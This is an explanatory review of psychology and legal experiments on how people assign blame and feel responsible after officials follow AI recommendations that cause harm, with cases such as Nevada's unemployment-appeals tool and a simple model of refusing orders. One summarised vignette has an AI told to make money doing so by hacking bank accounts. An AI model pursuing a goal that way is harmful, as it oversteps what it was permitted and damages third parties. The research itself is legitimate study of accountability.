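# Blame for following AI advice: how people judge themselves and others when the advice causes harm

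## What the question is and how blame is measured

Judges, doctors, caseworkers and other professionals now often receive a recommendation from an AI system before they make a decision about another person. In most cases, the recommendation takes effect only if the professional accepts it. If the professional does accept it and someone is harmed, responsibility could fall on the professional, the system, the company that built it or the organisation that deployed it. Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars have run experiments to find out whom people hold responsible, how responsible the decision-maker feels, and whether advice from a machine changes either.

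In Nevada, for example, when a resident appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, an official called an appeals referee hears the case and writes a ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the state's employment department chose a Google-run AI tool to speed up this process, then delayed it because it wasn't accurate enough. The tool uses the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and at least one referee reviews the recommendation. Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits* reports that officials estimated writing a ruling would take five minutes in some cases, down from several hours. Carson Now reported that in tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents, though the department's director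 said staff had fixed both faults. The contract with Google required that state workers judge the tool's decisions correct nine times out of ten, so a tool that only just met the contract would still give referees a wrong recommendation in one appeal out of ten.

In an invented case based on this real workflow, the tool recommends cutting off a claimant's payments and the referee signs the ruling. The claimant falls behind on the rent, and it later emerges that the tool applied the wrong statute. She could blame the referee, the tool, Google for building it, the department for relying on it, or the superior who ordered referees to use it.

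The referee is the *approver*, the person who has authority to accept or reject a recommendation and whose decision puts it into effect. The *adviser* is the source of the recommendation, whether an AI system or a human. An *observer* is anyone who judges the approver from outside, such as a citizen, a juror or a study participant.

This definition requires that a person have the authority to reject the advice, and some officials who work with automated systems lack it. In Australia, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a rules-based algorithm sorts older people into funding levels for care. Human assessors cannot change the result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the government had administered the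 system unreasonably, and the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews of contested decisions varied or set aside 132 and affirmed 92. Unlike the Nevada referee, an assessor in that system has no alternative to the algorithm's result, so it makes little sense to ask whether the assessor "followed" it.

### What "responsible" can mean

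Saying that the referee is responsible for the wrongful cut could mean several things. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, distinguished eight meanings in two surveys about bail decisions and asked participants whether they agreed with statements about each. *Causal responsibility* means that someone's decision led to the outcome. *Blame* is a negative moral judgement of someone for a harm. *Legal liability*, in their surveys, means that someone should compensate those harmed. Other statements concerned whose task it was to protect the defendant's rights, or whether the agent should justify the advice. One should also add *punishment*, a penalty that somebody actually imposes, such as a fine or a dismissal.

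Any of these can easily occur without the others. If the claimant's former employer had forged a document well enough to fool a careful reader, the referee's signature would still have caused the cut, but few people would blame the referee. If the referee had signed without reading the file, the claimant might blame the referee bitterly, while the department, having asked for five-minute rulings, disciplined nobody. Liability can arise without moral fault. Lima and colleagues point to strict and vicarious liability, under which a party pays for harm whether or not it behaved badly, and a state might likewise owe the claimant her money even if everyone involved had taken care. A legal challenge can also target a whole system. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting behind a social grant unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's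 *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

An observer may also sincerely blame an AI tool that cannot be held legally liable. Under American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that it cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim, so a court must trace responsibility to a human or a company. They use "blame" interchangeably with legal fault, meaning what a jury would find as fact, whereas most psychologists use it for a moral judgement, so readers need to check how each study uses the word.

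Ordinary people separate these meanings less than philosophers do. In the bail surveys, ratings of cause, blame, praise and liability tended to rise and fall together, while ratings of task, authority, skill and obligation formed another cluster. But one measure can change without another, so a result about responsibility is weak evidence about punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found that when a decision-maker followed advice, participants shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI one, but did not punish the decision-maker any less for having followed the human.

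Measures of blame also differ in who does the judging. *Felt responsibility* is how responsible the approver says he or she is for the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Don't blame me*, in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone with the help of an AI system. The last flight crashed whatever the participant chose, so everyone had a bad outcome to judge. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Separate items covered whether they had caused the crash, were to blame and should be punished.

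The blame that observers assign is separate from self-blame, and the two may not match. The Nevada referee might feel guilty about the case while newspapers blame Google, or might feel no guilt and lose the job. Observers have not yet judged anything when the referee decides whether to sign, but the decision can be influenced by *expected blame*, the blame that the referee thinks will follow if the ruling turns out badly. The referee may be wrong about this.

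### Three comparisons

The question "Does AI advice reduce blame?" is incomplete without a baseline. Researchers make three comparisons, and readers can easily mistake a result from one for an answer to another.

In an experiment reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy had participants read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge first gets advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Only the advice differs between versions, while the judge's decision and the death stay the same.

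The same method works for the benefits case if the wrongful cut is held constant. Comparing a referee who followed the tool with one who had no adviser (the *no-advice baseline*) shows whether introducing the tool changes how much the referee is blamed. Comparing a referee who followed the tool with one who overrode it, cutting the benefit when the tool recommended paying, shows which choice draws less blame once the referee has the tool. Comparing a referee who followed the tool with one who followed a senior colleague shows whether it matters that the adviser is a machine.

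Two invented examples show the difference. In the first, observers rate the referee's blame at 60 out of 100 for deciding alone, 60 for following the tool and 75 for overriding it. Following the tool brings no less blame than deciding alone, but the referee still has a reason to follow it because overriding it brings more. In the second, the ratings are 60 for deciding alone, 50 for following the tool and 45 for following a colleague. Someone who compared only the two advisers would correctly report that AI advice protects officials from blame less than human advice does, but might miss that it still gives them some protection.

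Many studies support only one of these comparisons. In the first of the two bail surveys by Lima and colleagues, for example, the judge followed the advice in every case, and participants rated the adviser. The survey can show how people see AI and human advisers, but not whether the judge would have received more blame for deciding alone or for overriding the advice. In the second survey, an AI system or a human judge decided without an adviser, and participants rated whichever had decided, so it does not test the effect of advice.

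### Why blame need not add up to 100

How much blame the referee deserves depends on what the referee did, knew and could control. There is little reason to think that blame is generally a fixed total, so that any blame placed on the tool or Google reduces the referee's. If two referees on a panel both sign a ruling without reading it, each has done the same thing as a lone referee who signs without reading, and the other's presence is hardly an excuse. Another party's conduct can affect the referee's blame by changing what the referee did, knew or could control. If the tool concealed a document, the referee knew less and may deserve less blame, just as they would if the document had been lost by accident.

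Compensation is different because the shares that various parties pay should add up to the claimant's loss, so legal studies often ask for percentages. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 mock jurors divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the company deploying an AI system, the user and the system itself. They then told the jurors that the system could not bear fault and had them divide it again. One juror initially gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror's figures became 12%, 47% and 41%. The user's share rose by six points, but scaling up the three remaining shares to total 100% gives the same figures, so the rise need not mean that the juror thought any worse of the user.

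Most psychological studies use a separate scale for each party, so participants can blame everyone heavily. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user, a total of 123.

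The evidence is mixed on whether people blame one party less when they blame another more. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to the story, blame ratings for the user fell, although the questionnaire did not require this, while ratings for the AI barely changed. In the probation experiment, by contrast, participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release but did not blame the judge any less. A finding that "people blame the AI" therefore does not show how much they blame the approver; that requires looking at the approver's own rating.

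### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from *scenario experiments*, in which participants read different versions of a story and rate the people in it. Researchers assign the versions at random. With enough participants, this makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, attitude to technology and everything else, so a difference in ratings too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the version they read. Random assignment does not make the story realistic, and Carro and Lagnado caution that these ratings are self-reports and may not reflect what people do in real decisions.

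A raw difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much people vary. Ozer and his co-authors asked for blame on a scale from 1 to 10 and converted it to run from 0 to 1. In their first study, a judge who followed the algorithm received about 0.09 *more* blame than one who decided alone, or some eight tenths of a point on the original scale. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers often use *Cohen's d*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of ratings within the groups:

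d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By a common rule of thumb 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effects on the judge's blame in that study ranged from 0.16 to 0.28. At 0.28, if ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen participant from the higher group gives a higher rating than one from the lower group about 58% of the time, against 50% if there were no difference. The researchers themselves say that effects of this size are unlikely to matter much for how people evaluate the judge overall. (Where each participant rates both parties, as in Carro and Lagnado's study, researchers usually divide by the spread of the individual differences instead, and the resulting figures are not directly comparable.)

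By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if one at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty when the true difference is zero. In a big enough study, even a tiny difference can be significant. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* found that participants placed more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 with a human adviser and 35.7 with an AI. That difference is significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which was about 26 points.

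A *null result*, where the difference is not significant, does not show that the true difference is zero, because the study may simply have been too small to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, helps in interpreting such a result. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether jurors who credit everyday AI systems with planning and self-control also assign more fault to the AI. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.12, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.25. There may be no association or a weak one, but a moderate one of 0.30 or more looks unlikely.

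Null results matter a good deal here because the prediction being tested is that following an algorithm protects the approver from blame. When Ozer and his co-authors repeated their experiment with 1,423 new participants, the increase in blame shrank and was no longer significant. This weakens the case that following the algorithm raises blame, but it doesn't support the idea that following it lowers blame. The estimated effect was still an increase, and the researchers put the probability of a significant effect in the opposite direction at about 1%.

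### Refusing an order and overriding an adviser

The practical worry is that AI advice could make officials more willing to do something their superiors want but they think is wrong. One reason an official might refuse is to avoid blame. If superiors could present the action as the output of an AI system, with the official merely approving it, the official might expect less personal blame and find it easier to sign. Whether that would happen, and whether it would weaken the pressure to refuse enough to matter, depends on how much blame the official expects and what else they stand to lose.

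*Refusal* here means declining to carry out an action that superiors want, which is more than overriding an adviser. A Nevada referee who rejects the tool's draft because it cites the wrong law is overriding the tool, which is part of the job and presumably what the department wants. A referee who is told to clear the backlog by signing a thousand denials and won't do it is refusing, and risks being fired. The distinction can disappear if management treats every departure from the tool as disobedience. But the judge in the probation story has no superior pressing for release and faces no penalty for ignoring the algorithm. Experiments of that kind can show how much blame an approver would receive for following or rejecting the advice, but because they include no order from a superior, they leave out most of what makes refusing risky.

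## Why AI advice might lower or raise blame, and when that would stop a refusal

When the Nevada referee signs a wrong denial that an AI tool recommended, the recommendation could lessen the referee's blame, because the mistake didn't start with the referee, or increase it, because the referee's job was to catch the mistake. Psychologists and legal scholars have defended versions of both views, and an official who is thinking of refusing an order has reason to care which is right.

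### Why advice might protect the approver

*Attribution theory*, which the psychologist Fritz Heider introduced in 1958, describes how people explain behaviour. Observers attribute an act either to the person (their character or beliefs, for example) or to the situation. They tend to judge an act more harshly if they think the person intended it and chose it freely, and less harshly if outside pressure seems to explain it.

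*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* applies the theory to advice. An adviser who encourages a selfish act is an outside influence, so observers should see the act as less intended than the same act without advice, and punish it less. If the adviser encourages generosity and the person acts selfishly anyway, the advice can't explain the act, so observers should attribute it to the person's character and punish it more.

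By the same logic, an AI system should protect the approver less than a colleague would. People generally see less intent in an AI system than in a human, so they should shift less responsibility onto it. Some managers seem to expect this. The same paper cites research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advisers to algorithms.

All of this assumes that observers think the advice made a difference. Harold Kelley, another attribution theorist, proposed that people become less sure of one cause when other possible causes are present, which psychologists call *discounting*. Shaklee and Fischhoff, in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, tested this with 24 everyday events, such as a woman named Susan giving $25 to a cancer research fund. Participants estimated the probability that a given fact, such as Susan's habit of giving to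 charity, had contributed to the event. Mentioning a second possible reason, such as the recent death from cancer of someone close to her, changed the average estimate across all the events by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the researchers told participants that one reason had definitely contributed, estimates for the other were 0.12 lower on average, and lower in 44 of 48 comparisons.

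These participants were judging the causes of ordinary events, not blaming anyone. If blame works similarly, the tool's recommendation would do little to reduce the referee's blame unless observers believed that it swayed the decision.

Another difficulty is that the referee never meant to harm the claimant. Perceived intent matters a lot when someone takes money for themselves, but less when someone makes a mistake at work. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe earlier experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the agent wanted and believed. Outcomes counted far more when people assigned blame or punishment, and people blamed and punished the same reckless act more when the harm was severe. According to Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), observers who think a harm was unintentional go on to ask whether the person should have prevented it and could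 have. The referee should have checked the ruling with or without the tool. The tool would therefore reduce the referee's blame mainly by making the harm harder to prevent, for example if a careful person could not have found its error in the time available.

The legal scholar Harry Surden gives a reason for following advice that doesn't depend on intent. In a passage of *Ethics of AI in Law* (2020) that Ozer and colleagues quote, he imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can cite a seemingly precise number that the judge chose to override. A judge who follows the recommendation is safer because she "can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification". Surden considers this incentive a problem because the scores look more exact than they are, and relying on them shifts accountability from the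 judge to the system and, where a company owns the algorithm, from the public sector to the private sector.

*Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* reports three experiments that fit the claim about overriding. Participants rated people who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than people who lacked it, even when both had acted identically. Participants could more easily imagine ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. A high risk score gives a judge this kind of knowledge, but the experiments measured judgments of causation, and blame may not follow those exactly.

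*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models judges as being penalized less for a mistake that matches a recommendation, and illustrates this with anecdotes. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a person freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. Albright's example of how following a recommendation protects judges is less convincing. Judges in New York City routinely said that they had released people only because the law forced them to, which is a much better excuse than a recommendation they were free to reject.

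### Why blame might stay with the approver

People may treat an AI system as a tool and hold the person using it responsible. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, argue that people see an AI system as a "constrained implementer", which works within limits that humans have set. On this account, people assign responsibility to the human working with the AI because only the human has real discretion and can question or override the output.

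In one of their experiments, 602 participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a second employee. An internal investigation found that the team had made an error, but the story did not indicate who was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100. When the error was a filing mistake, they gave the employee an average of 65 with an AI partner and 54 with a human one. The gap was slightly larger when the team had falsified clients' finances. Participants also thought the employee had more autonomy relative to the AI than relative to a colleague, and this accounted statistically for just under half of the gap in responsibility.

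People applied the same reasoning to themselves. In another experiment, participants who imagined being on the team assigned themselves 56 points of responsibility when their partner was an AI and 45 when it was a colleague. If real officials react like this, working with an AI system could make them feel more responsible.

The design leaves room for doubt because each slider covered both partners, so any responsibility that participants were unwilling to give the AI automatically went to the human. Nobody in the stories worked alone, so the results can't show whether adding an AI system raises or lowers a person's responsibility. The AI was also a teammate that shared the work, which differs somewhat from an adviser whose recommendation a person accepts or rejects. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad delegated authority or if procedures tightly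 constrained the human. A referee who has five minutes per ruling and a manager who expects agreement might also seem rather constrained.

The abdication argument goes further, implying that following advice can increase the blame on the approver. *Perceived abdication* is an observer's belief that the approver let the adviser decide instead of using his or her own judgement. The public entrusts judges with making decisions, so a judge who defers to an algorithm may seem not to have done the job. Ozer and colleagues measured this belief by asking participants whose evaluation the judge's decision reflected and whose it should have reflected. Participants often commented that judges should exercise their own judgement, and one wrote that "they hold the office".

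This argument fits poorly with attribution theory. Observers can excuse the referee only if they believe the tool swayed the decision, but that belief could also convince them that the referee abdicated responsibility. Their reaction probably depends on whether they think the referee was entitled to rely on the tool. Few people would accuse a doctor of abdicating responsibility by trusting a routine blood test, but they might well accuse a referee who trusted a tool that sometimes cites the wrong law.

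### What the arguments predict

The table shows what each argument implies for the approver's blame when the decision and the harm stay the same. Some entries are inferences because not every argument covers every comparison.

| Argument | Following AI advice or deciding alone | Following or overriding AI advice | Following an AI or a human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution theory | Less blame for following | Less blame for following | More blame with an AI |
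| Surden's argument | Less blame for following | Less blame for following | Perhaps less with an AI, because a score looks precise |
| Constrained tool | Little difference | Little difference, since the human decides either way | More blame with an AI |
| Abdication | More blame for following | More blame for following | Unclear, since deferring to a colleague may also look like abdication |

Attribution theory and the tool argument disagree about whether AI advice protects an official from blame at all, but both imply that it protects less than human advice does. Both therefore fit a finding of more blame for following an AI than for following a human, and a no-advice baseline is needed to distinguish them. Comparing officials who follow the advice with those who override it is the best test of the abdication argument, the only one of the four that implies an official looks better for having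 rejected the advice. The probation experiment by Ozer and colleagues makes both comparisons and also tests Surden's argument.

### A simple model of refusal

The model below is only an illustration of how far blame would have to change before an official gave in, and its numbers are invented. Suppose superiors order a referee to sign a batch of denials that the referee thinks are wrong. The referee refuses when

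pF + M > qR + S

where

- p is the chance that harm occurs and someone traces it to the referee;
- F is the blame the referee would then expect for having followed;
- M is the burden of feeling responsible;
- q is the chance that the refusal later looks wrong;
- R is the blame the referee would then expect for having refused;
- S is the cost of defying superiors, such as a lost promotion or a lost job.

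The left side is the expected harm to the referee from signing, and the right side is the expected harm from refusing, both in the same arbitrary units. F and R count only in part because the blame may never come. M counts in full because the referee knows who signed the denials even if nobody else finds out. S counts in full because in the model the superiors are certain to react.

Let p = 0.3, F = 100, M = 40, q = 0.2, R = 100 and S = 45. Signing totals 0.3 × 100 + 40 = 70, and refusing totals 0.2 × 100 + 45 = 65. The referee refuses because that total is lower, though only by 5.

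Now suppose the superiors have an AI tool prepare the denials and tell the referee that the job is only to approve them. If the referee expects observers to put part of the blame on the tool, F falls, and the referee signs once F is below about 83. If the decision no longer feels like the referee's own, M falls, and the referee signs once M is below 35. Surden's argument concerns R, which rises because refusing now means contradicting a recommendation in every file, and that would look bad if the denials turned out to be correct. The referee signs once R is above 125. Each threshold holds only if the other numbers stay the same.

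Several smaller changes can together stop a refusal. If F falls to 92, M falls to 38 and R rises to 110, none crosses its own threshold, but the loss from signing is 65.6 and the loss from refusing is 67, so the referee signs. AI advice could also make refusal more likely. If the referee expects the public to see approval as abdication and F rises to 120, the loss from signing is 76. AI advice might change the probabilities too. For instance, a record of who approved each recommendation would make harm easier to trace and so raise p.

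F and R are expected blame, so a referee who finds Surden's argument persuasive may sign for that reason, even if the public would have blamed the referee as much as before. Experiments with observers help explain refusals only to the extent that officials predict observers' reactions correctly. Experiments on overriding are also an imperfect guide to R, because someone who would criticise a judge for ignoring a risk score might admire an official for defying an order.

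The model leaves out a good deal. For example, some people who refuse orders don't weigh pros and cons at all, and would say they simply could not do it. The model can represent them with a very large M, but this adds little to saying they won't sign.

For everyone else, S may matter more than all the effects of AI advice combined. In the example, the referee signs once S rises from 45 to just over 50, a smaller proportional change than F, M or R would need. If S were 100, the total against refusing would be 120, and the referee would sign with or without the tool. If S were 5, that total would be 25, and the referee would refuse even if the tool removed all of the expected blame for following, because M alone puts 40 against signing. A change in F or R therefore changes the decision only for officials whose totals against refusing and signing are already close.

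Superiors can also raise S directly, without an AI system, by threatening to fire people who refuse. Legal protection for people who refuse would lower S. If the tool halved F, signing would leave the referee in the original example worse off by 55, and the referee would sign. If the law also reduced S from 45 to 30, refusing would leave the referee worse off by 50, and the referee would still refuse.

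## How responsible people feel after following AI advice

In the model of refusal, superiors who want a signature benefit if an AI tool reduces M, the burden of feeling responsible. Experiments have produced seemingly conflicting results on whether that happens. People felt less responsible for a bad outcome when an AI system was involved in some experiments, and more responsible in others. In an experiment that paid people according to what they did, whether the advice came from an AI system or a human made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the experiments compared.

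### When the system leaves only one option

Faas and colleagues ran their drone study to find out how people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of delivery flights. In every flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm went off as control passed to the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

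The simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the remaining actions always included the one that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were for it.

Felt responsibility dropped only in the group with one action left. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers compared the groups by ranking all 274 answers, which gave a test statistic, H, of 98.87. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants (98.87 / 273 = 0.36) shows that roughly 36% of the variation in ranks goes with the group, which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

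The six-action group is close to a no-advice baseline because the system ruled nothing out for them. People left with two actions did not feel detectably less responsible than that group, even though the system had removed two thirds of their options. But each group had fewer than 70 people, so the study could have missed a small decline.

Participants with several actions to choose from felt responsible for the last crash even though nobody could have prevented it, so their feelings seem to have depended on the choice they appeared to have rather than the control they really had. Participants with only one action left also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for having understood or foreseen it. This fits the usual philosophical account, in which a person is responsible only if they contributed to the outcome and knew enough about what they were doing.

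Even the one-action group could reject what the system offered, but rejecting did nothing to save the drone, and Faas and colleagues call it a "pseudo-choice". Participants rarely rejected an offer. The paper's results section counts 50 rejections in 2,800 decisions, while its discussion gives 44. Of the 50, 22 came from the one-action group, more than from any other. The group that felt least responsible therefore rejected most often, presumably because its members had no other way to disagree.

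The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI system. The abstract states that ratings of the system did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups (H was 11.35, or about 4% of the variation by the same calculation). Even if the results section is right, that difference is much smaller than the drop in how responsible participants felt.

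The design may have exaggerated the drop. The one-action group could hardly make a mistake in the first nine flights, because the only action available was the correct one. The other groups made more mistakes. When the tenth drone crashed, people in the one-action group had good reason to think the system had failed, but people who had already crashed a few drones might well have assumed they were at fault again.

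If the result holds outside the laboratory, the Nevada referee would probably still feel responsible, because referees can reject the tool's draft and write a different ruling. The assessors in Australia's aged-care system, who cannot change the algorithm's result, are much closer to the one-action group. A department that wanted to reduce M might therefore achieve more by removing officials' alternatives than by adding a recommendation they are free to reject. For example, it could use software that makes it easy to approve and nearly impossible to do anything else.

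### When an AI system takes a colleague's place

Nyilasy and colleagues kept people's options the same and varied whether they worked with an AI system or a human colleague. They ran four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, about loan mistakes made by these two-member teams. The table shows the average share of responsibility, out of 100, that participants assigned to themselves or to the employee they were judging.

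| Who judged | What went wrong | AI partner | Human partner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team member (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Team member (296) | Loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| Team member (about 300) | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| Observer (about 300) | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Observer (about 300) | Falsified client finances | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 or 14.2 |
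| Observer (about 300) | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |

(The paper gives two different averages for observers who read about falsified finances with an AI partner, one in its text and one in its summary table.)

People took 7 to 10 points more responsibility when their partner was an AI system than when it was a human, even though nothing in the story suggested that they had done anything wrong. They still took far less than all the blame. With an AI partner they gave themselves between 48 and 59 points, where 50 is an even split, and with a human partner they gave themselves somewhat less than 50. Part of the difference, then, is that people gave themselves the benefit of the doubt with a colleague but not with an AI.

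The smallest gap, 7 points, came from an experiment with a single slider running from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". Those labels don't mention the partner, so reluctance to hold a machine responsible should distort the answers less than on a shared slider. That may make 7 points the safer estimate of how much more responsible people feel.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of the gap to *perceived autonomy*, or how free each partner seems to make its own decisions. In the experiment about falsified finances and filing errors, observers used similar sliders for autonomy, and gave the employee 17.6 points more of it, on average, when the partner was an AI system. Among people who had read about the same kind of partner, each extra point of autonomy went with 0.30 extra points of responsibility. The part of the gap that runs through autonomy, in a statistical sense, is roughly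 the product of the two:

17.6 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 points, out of a total gap of 12.2.

The remaining 6.8 points need another explanation. The 5.3 points are also less certain than the total, because the researchers randomly assigned the partner but not how autonomous it seemed. Some participants may have set the autonomy sliders to match the answer they had just given about responsibility.

The researchers also tested two rival explanations, and the results supported neither. The first was that working with AI makes people feel replaceable, so they own up to mistakes to restore their sense of worth. But people with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people hold the human responsible because an AI system has no real mind. Participants thought the AI system had less of a mind than a colleague,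 but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. On this evidence, people excuse the AI system because it seems to have little freedom, regardless of how much of a mind they think it has.

All four experiments asked about imagined mistakes in bank lending, and the researchers preregistered none of them, which left more room to choose an analysis after seeing the data. The gap appeared in every experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that the AI system was a teammate rather than an adviser, and nobody worked alone. Both kinds of partner may have made people feel less responsible than they would have alone, with the AI system having the smaller effect.

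Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability in an industry* describes research by Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on managers' ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who relied directly on an AI system's recommendation felt more responsible than those who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also received more blame for bad outcomes and were less willing to go ahead with the decision. The university's account doesn't give the size of these differences.

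Both conditions of that study involved AI; the difference was whether other people stood between the AI system and the manager. This matters for government offices, where an official may see only a file that junior staff have prepared from the system's output. Such an official might feel less responsible than one who uses the tool alone, but more because of the staff's involvement than the AI's.

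*Me and the Other*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three related experiments in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. The managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. In versions without an ethical violation, the source of the recommendation made no difference. The article suggests that managers could assume the human resources specialists knew what they were doing, but could not share responsibility with an algorithm in the same way. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch argue in *Managerial advice-taking* that managers take advice partly to share responsibility, so they may well value being able to share it with specialists.

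### When people go easier on themselves

In some studies, by contrast, people felt less responsible after following an algorithm than after following a person. *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) asked people to imagine going into a shop to buy a particular phone. Either a clerk or an algorithm-based website suggested a different model, which they bought, and it turned out worse than the one they had wanted. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their responsibility for the choice at 6.6 on average after following the website and 8.4 after following the clerk. When they imagined the same situation again a year later, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1.

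A gap of almost two points out of ten would be large, but the study is weak evidence for it. The researchers recruited 85 people and kept 38, after dropping 26 for inconsistent answers and others for incomplete or slow ones. Only the second of the two differences was statistically significant. The questionnaire had eight items on responsibility, regret, disappointment and guilt, and participants answered it twice, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ between the website and the clerk.

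In a larger study, *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska had 212 people imagine buying flights, a winter jacket and shares. Those who followed bad advice also reported similar regret and disappointment whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The regret score included an item on personal responsibility, but answers to the score's items were not very consistent with one another, so the study might have missed a real difference.

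*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) provides the best evidence that people use AI systems as an excuse. It reports three preregistered experiments with 1,259 participants in total. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger, consulted Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts, and then kept $8. Each participant read two versions, one in which Delphi had called the split ethical and one in which it had called it unethical. They rated how bad the person who kept the $8 should feel and how much blame that person deserved, on scales from −50 (worst) to 50.

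| | Delphi approved | Delphi disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Judging Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley only when Delphi had approved. They judged themselves 6.6 points more leniently when it approved than when it disapproved, which may be evidence that AI advice can lower M. But it is unclear whether approval eased people's consciences or disapproval troubled them, because the study had no version with neutral advice or no advice, as Dong and Bocian acknowledge.

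Ratings of Riley moved the opposite way, with participants judging Riley more harshly for following Delphi's approval than for ignoring its disapproval. That would fit the abdication argument, although participants were not asked whether Riley had let the machine decide. If the pattern is general, an official who follows AI advice could feel relatively innocent while other people judge them unusually harshly.

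In another of the experiments, participants judged a man or a woman who kept the $8, either after Delphi had approved or without consulting it. This is one of the few comparisons with a no-advice baseline. When the person shared the participant's gender, the average rating was −0.5 with Delphi's approval and −9.9 without Delphi. When the person was of the other gender, the averages were −7.6 with approval and −8.6 without Delphi. AI approval seems to have helped people excuse someone they identified with, but to have made little difference for anyone else. This result should be treated with some caution because each group had only about 70 people and the paper appears to have swapped the statistical tests for the two comparisons.

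The remaining experiment concerned a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen an "Assertive" driving mode. People judged themselves slightly more leniently (−32.6) than they judged another owner (−36.0), and saw slightly more agency in the car when it was their own.

This contradicts Nyilasy and colleagues less directly than it might seem. They also found that people went easier on themselves than on others. When the partner was an AI system, team members gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than observers gave an employee called Jo. When the partner was a colleague, the difference was 9.8 points. Dong and Bocian did not include a human adviser. Their participants may have used Delphi as an excuse, but a friend who said that keeping $8 was fine might have served as well or better.

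### Advice to lie for money

In all of these studies except the drone study, people only imagined what they had done. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave 1,817 people a real chance to cheat. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the result, which nobody could check. A randomly chosen tenth of them were paid according to their report, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, an early language model, had generated the rest.

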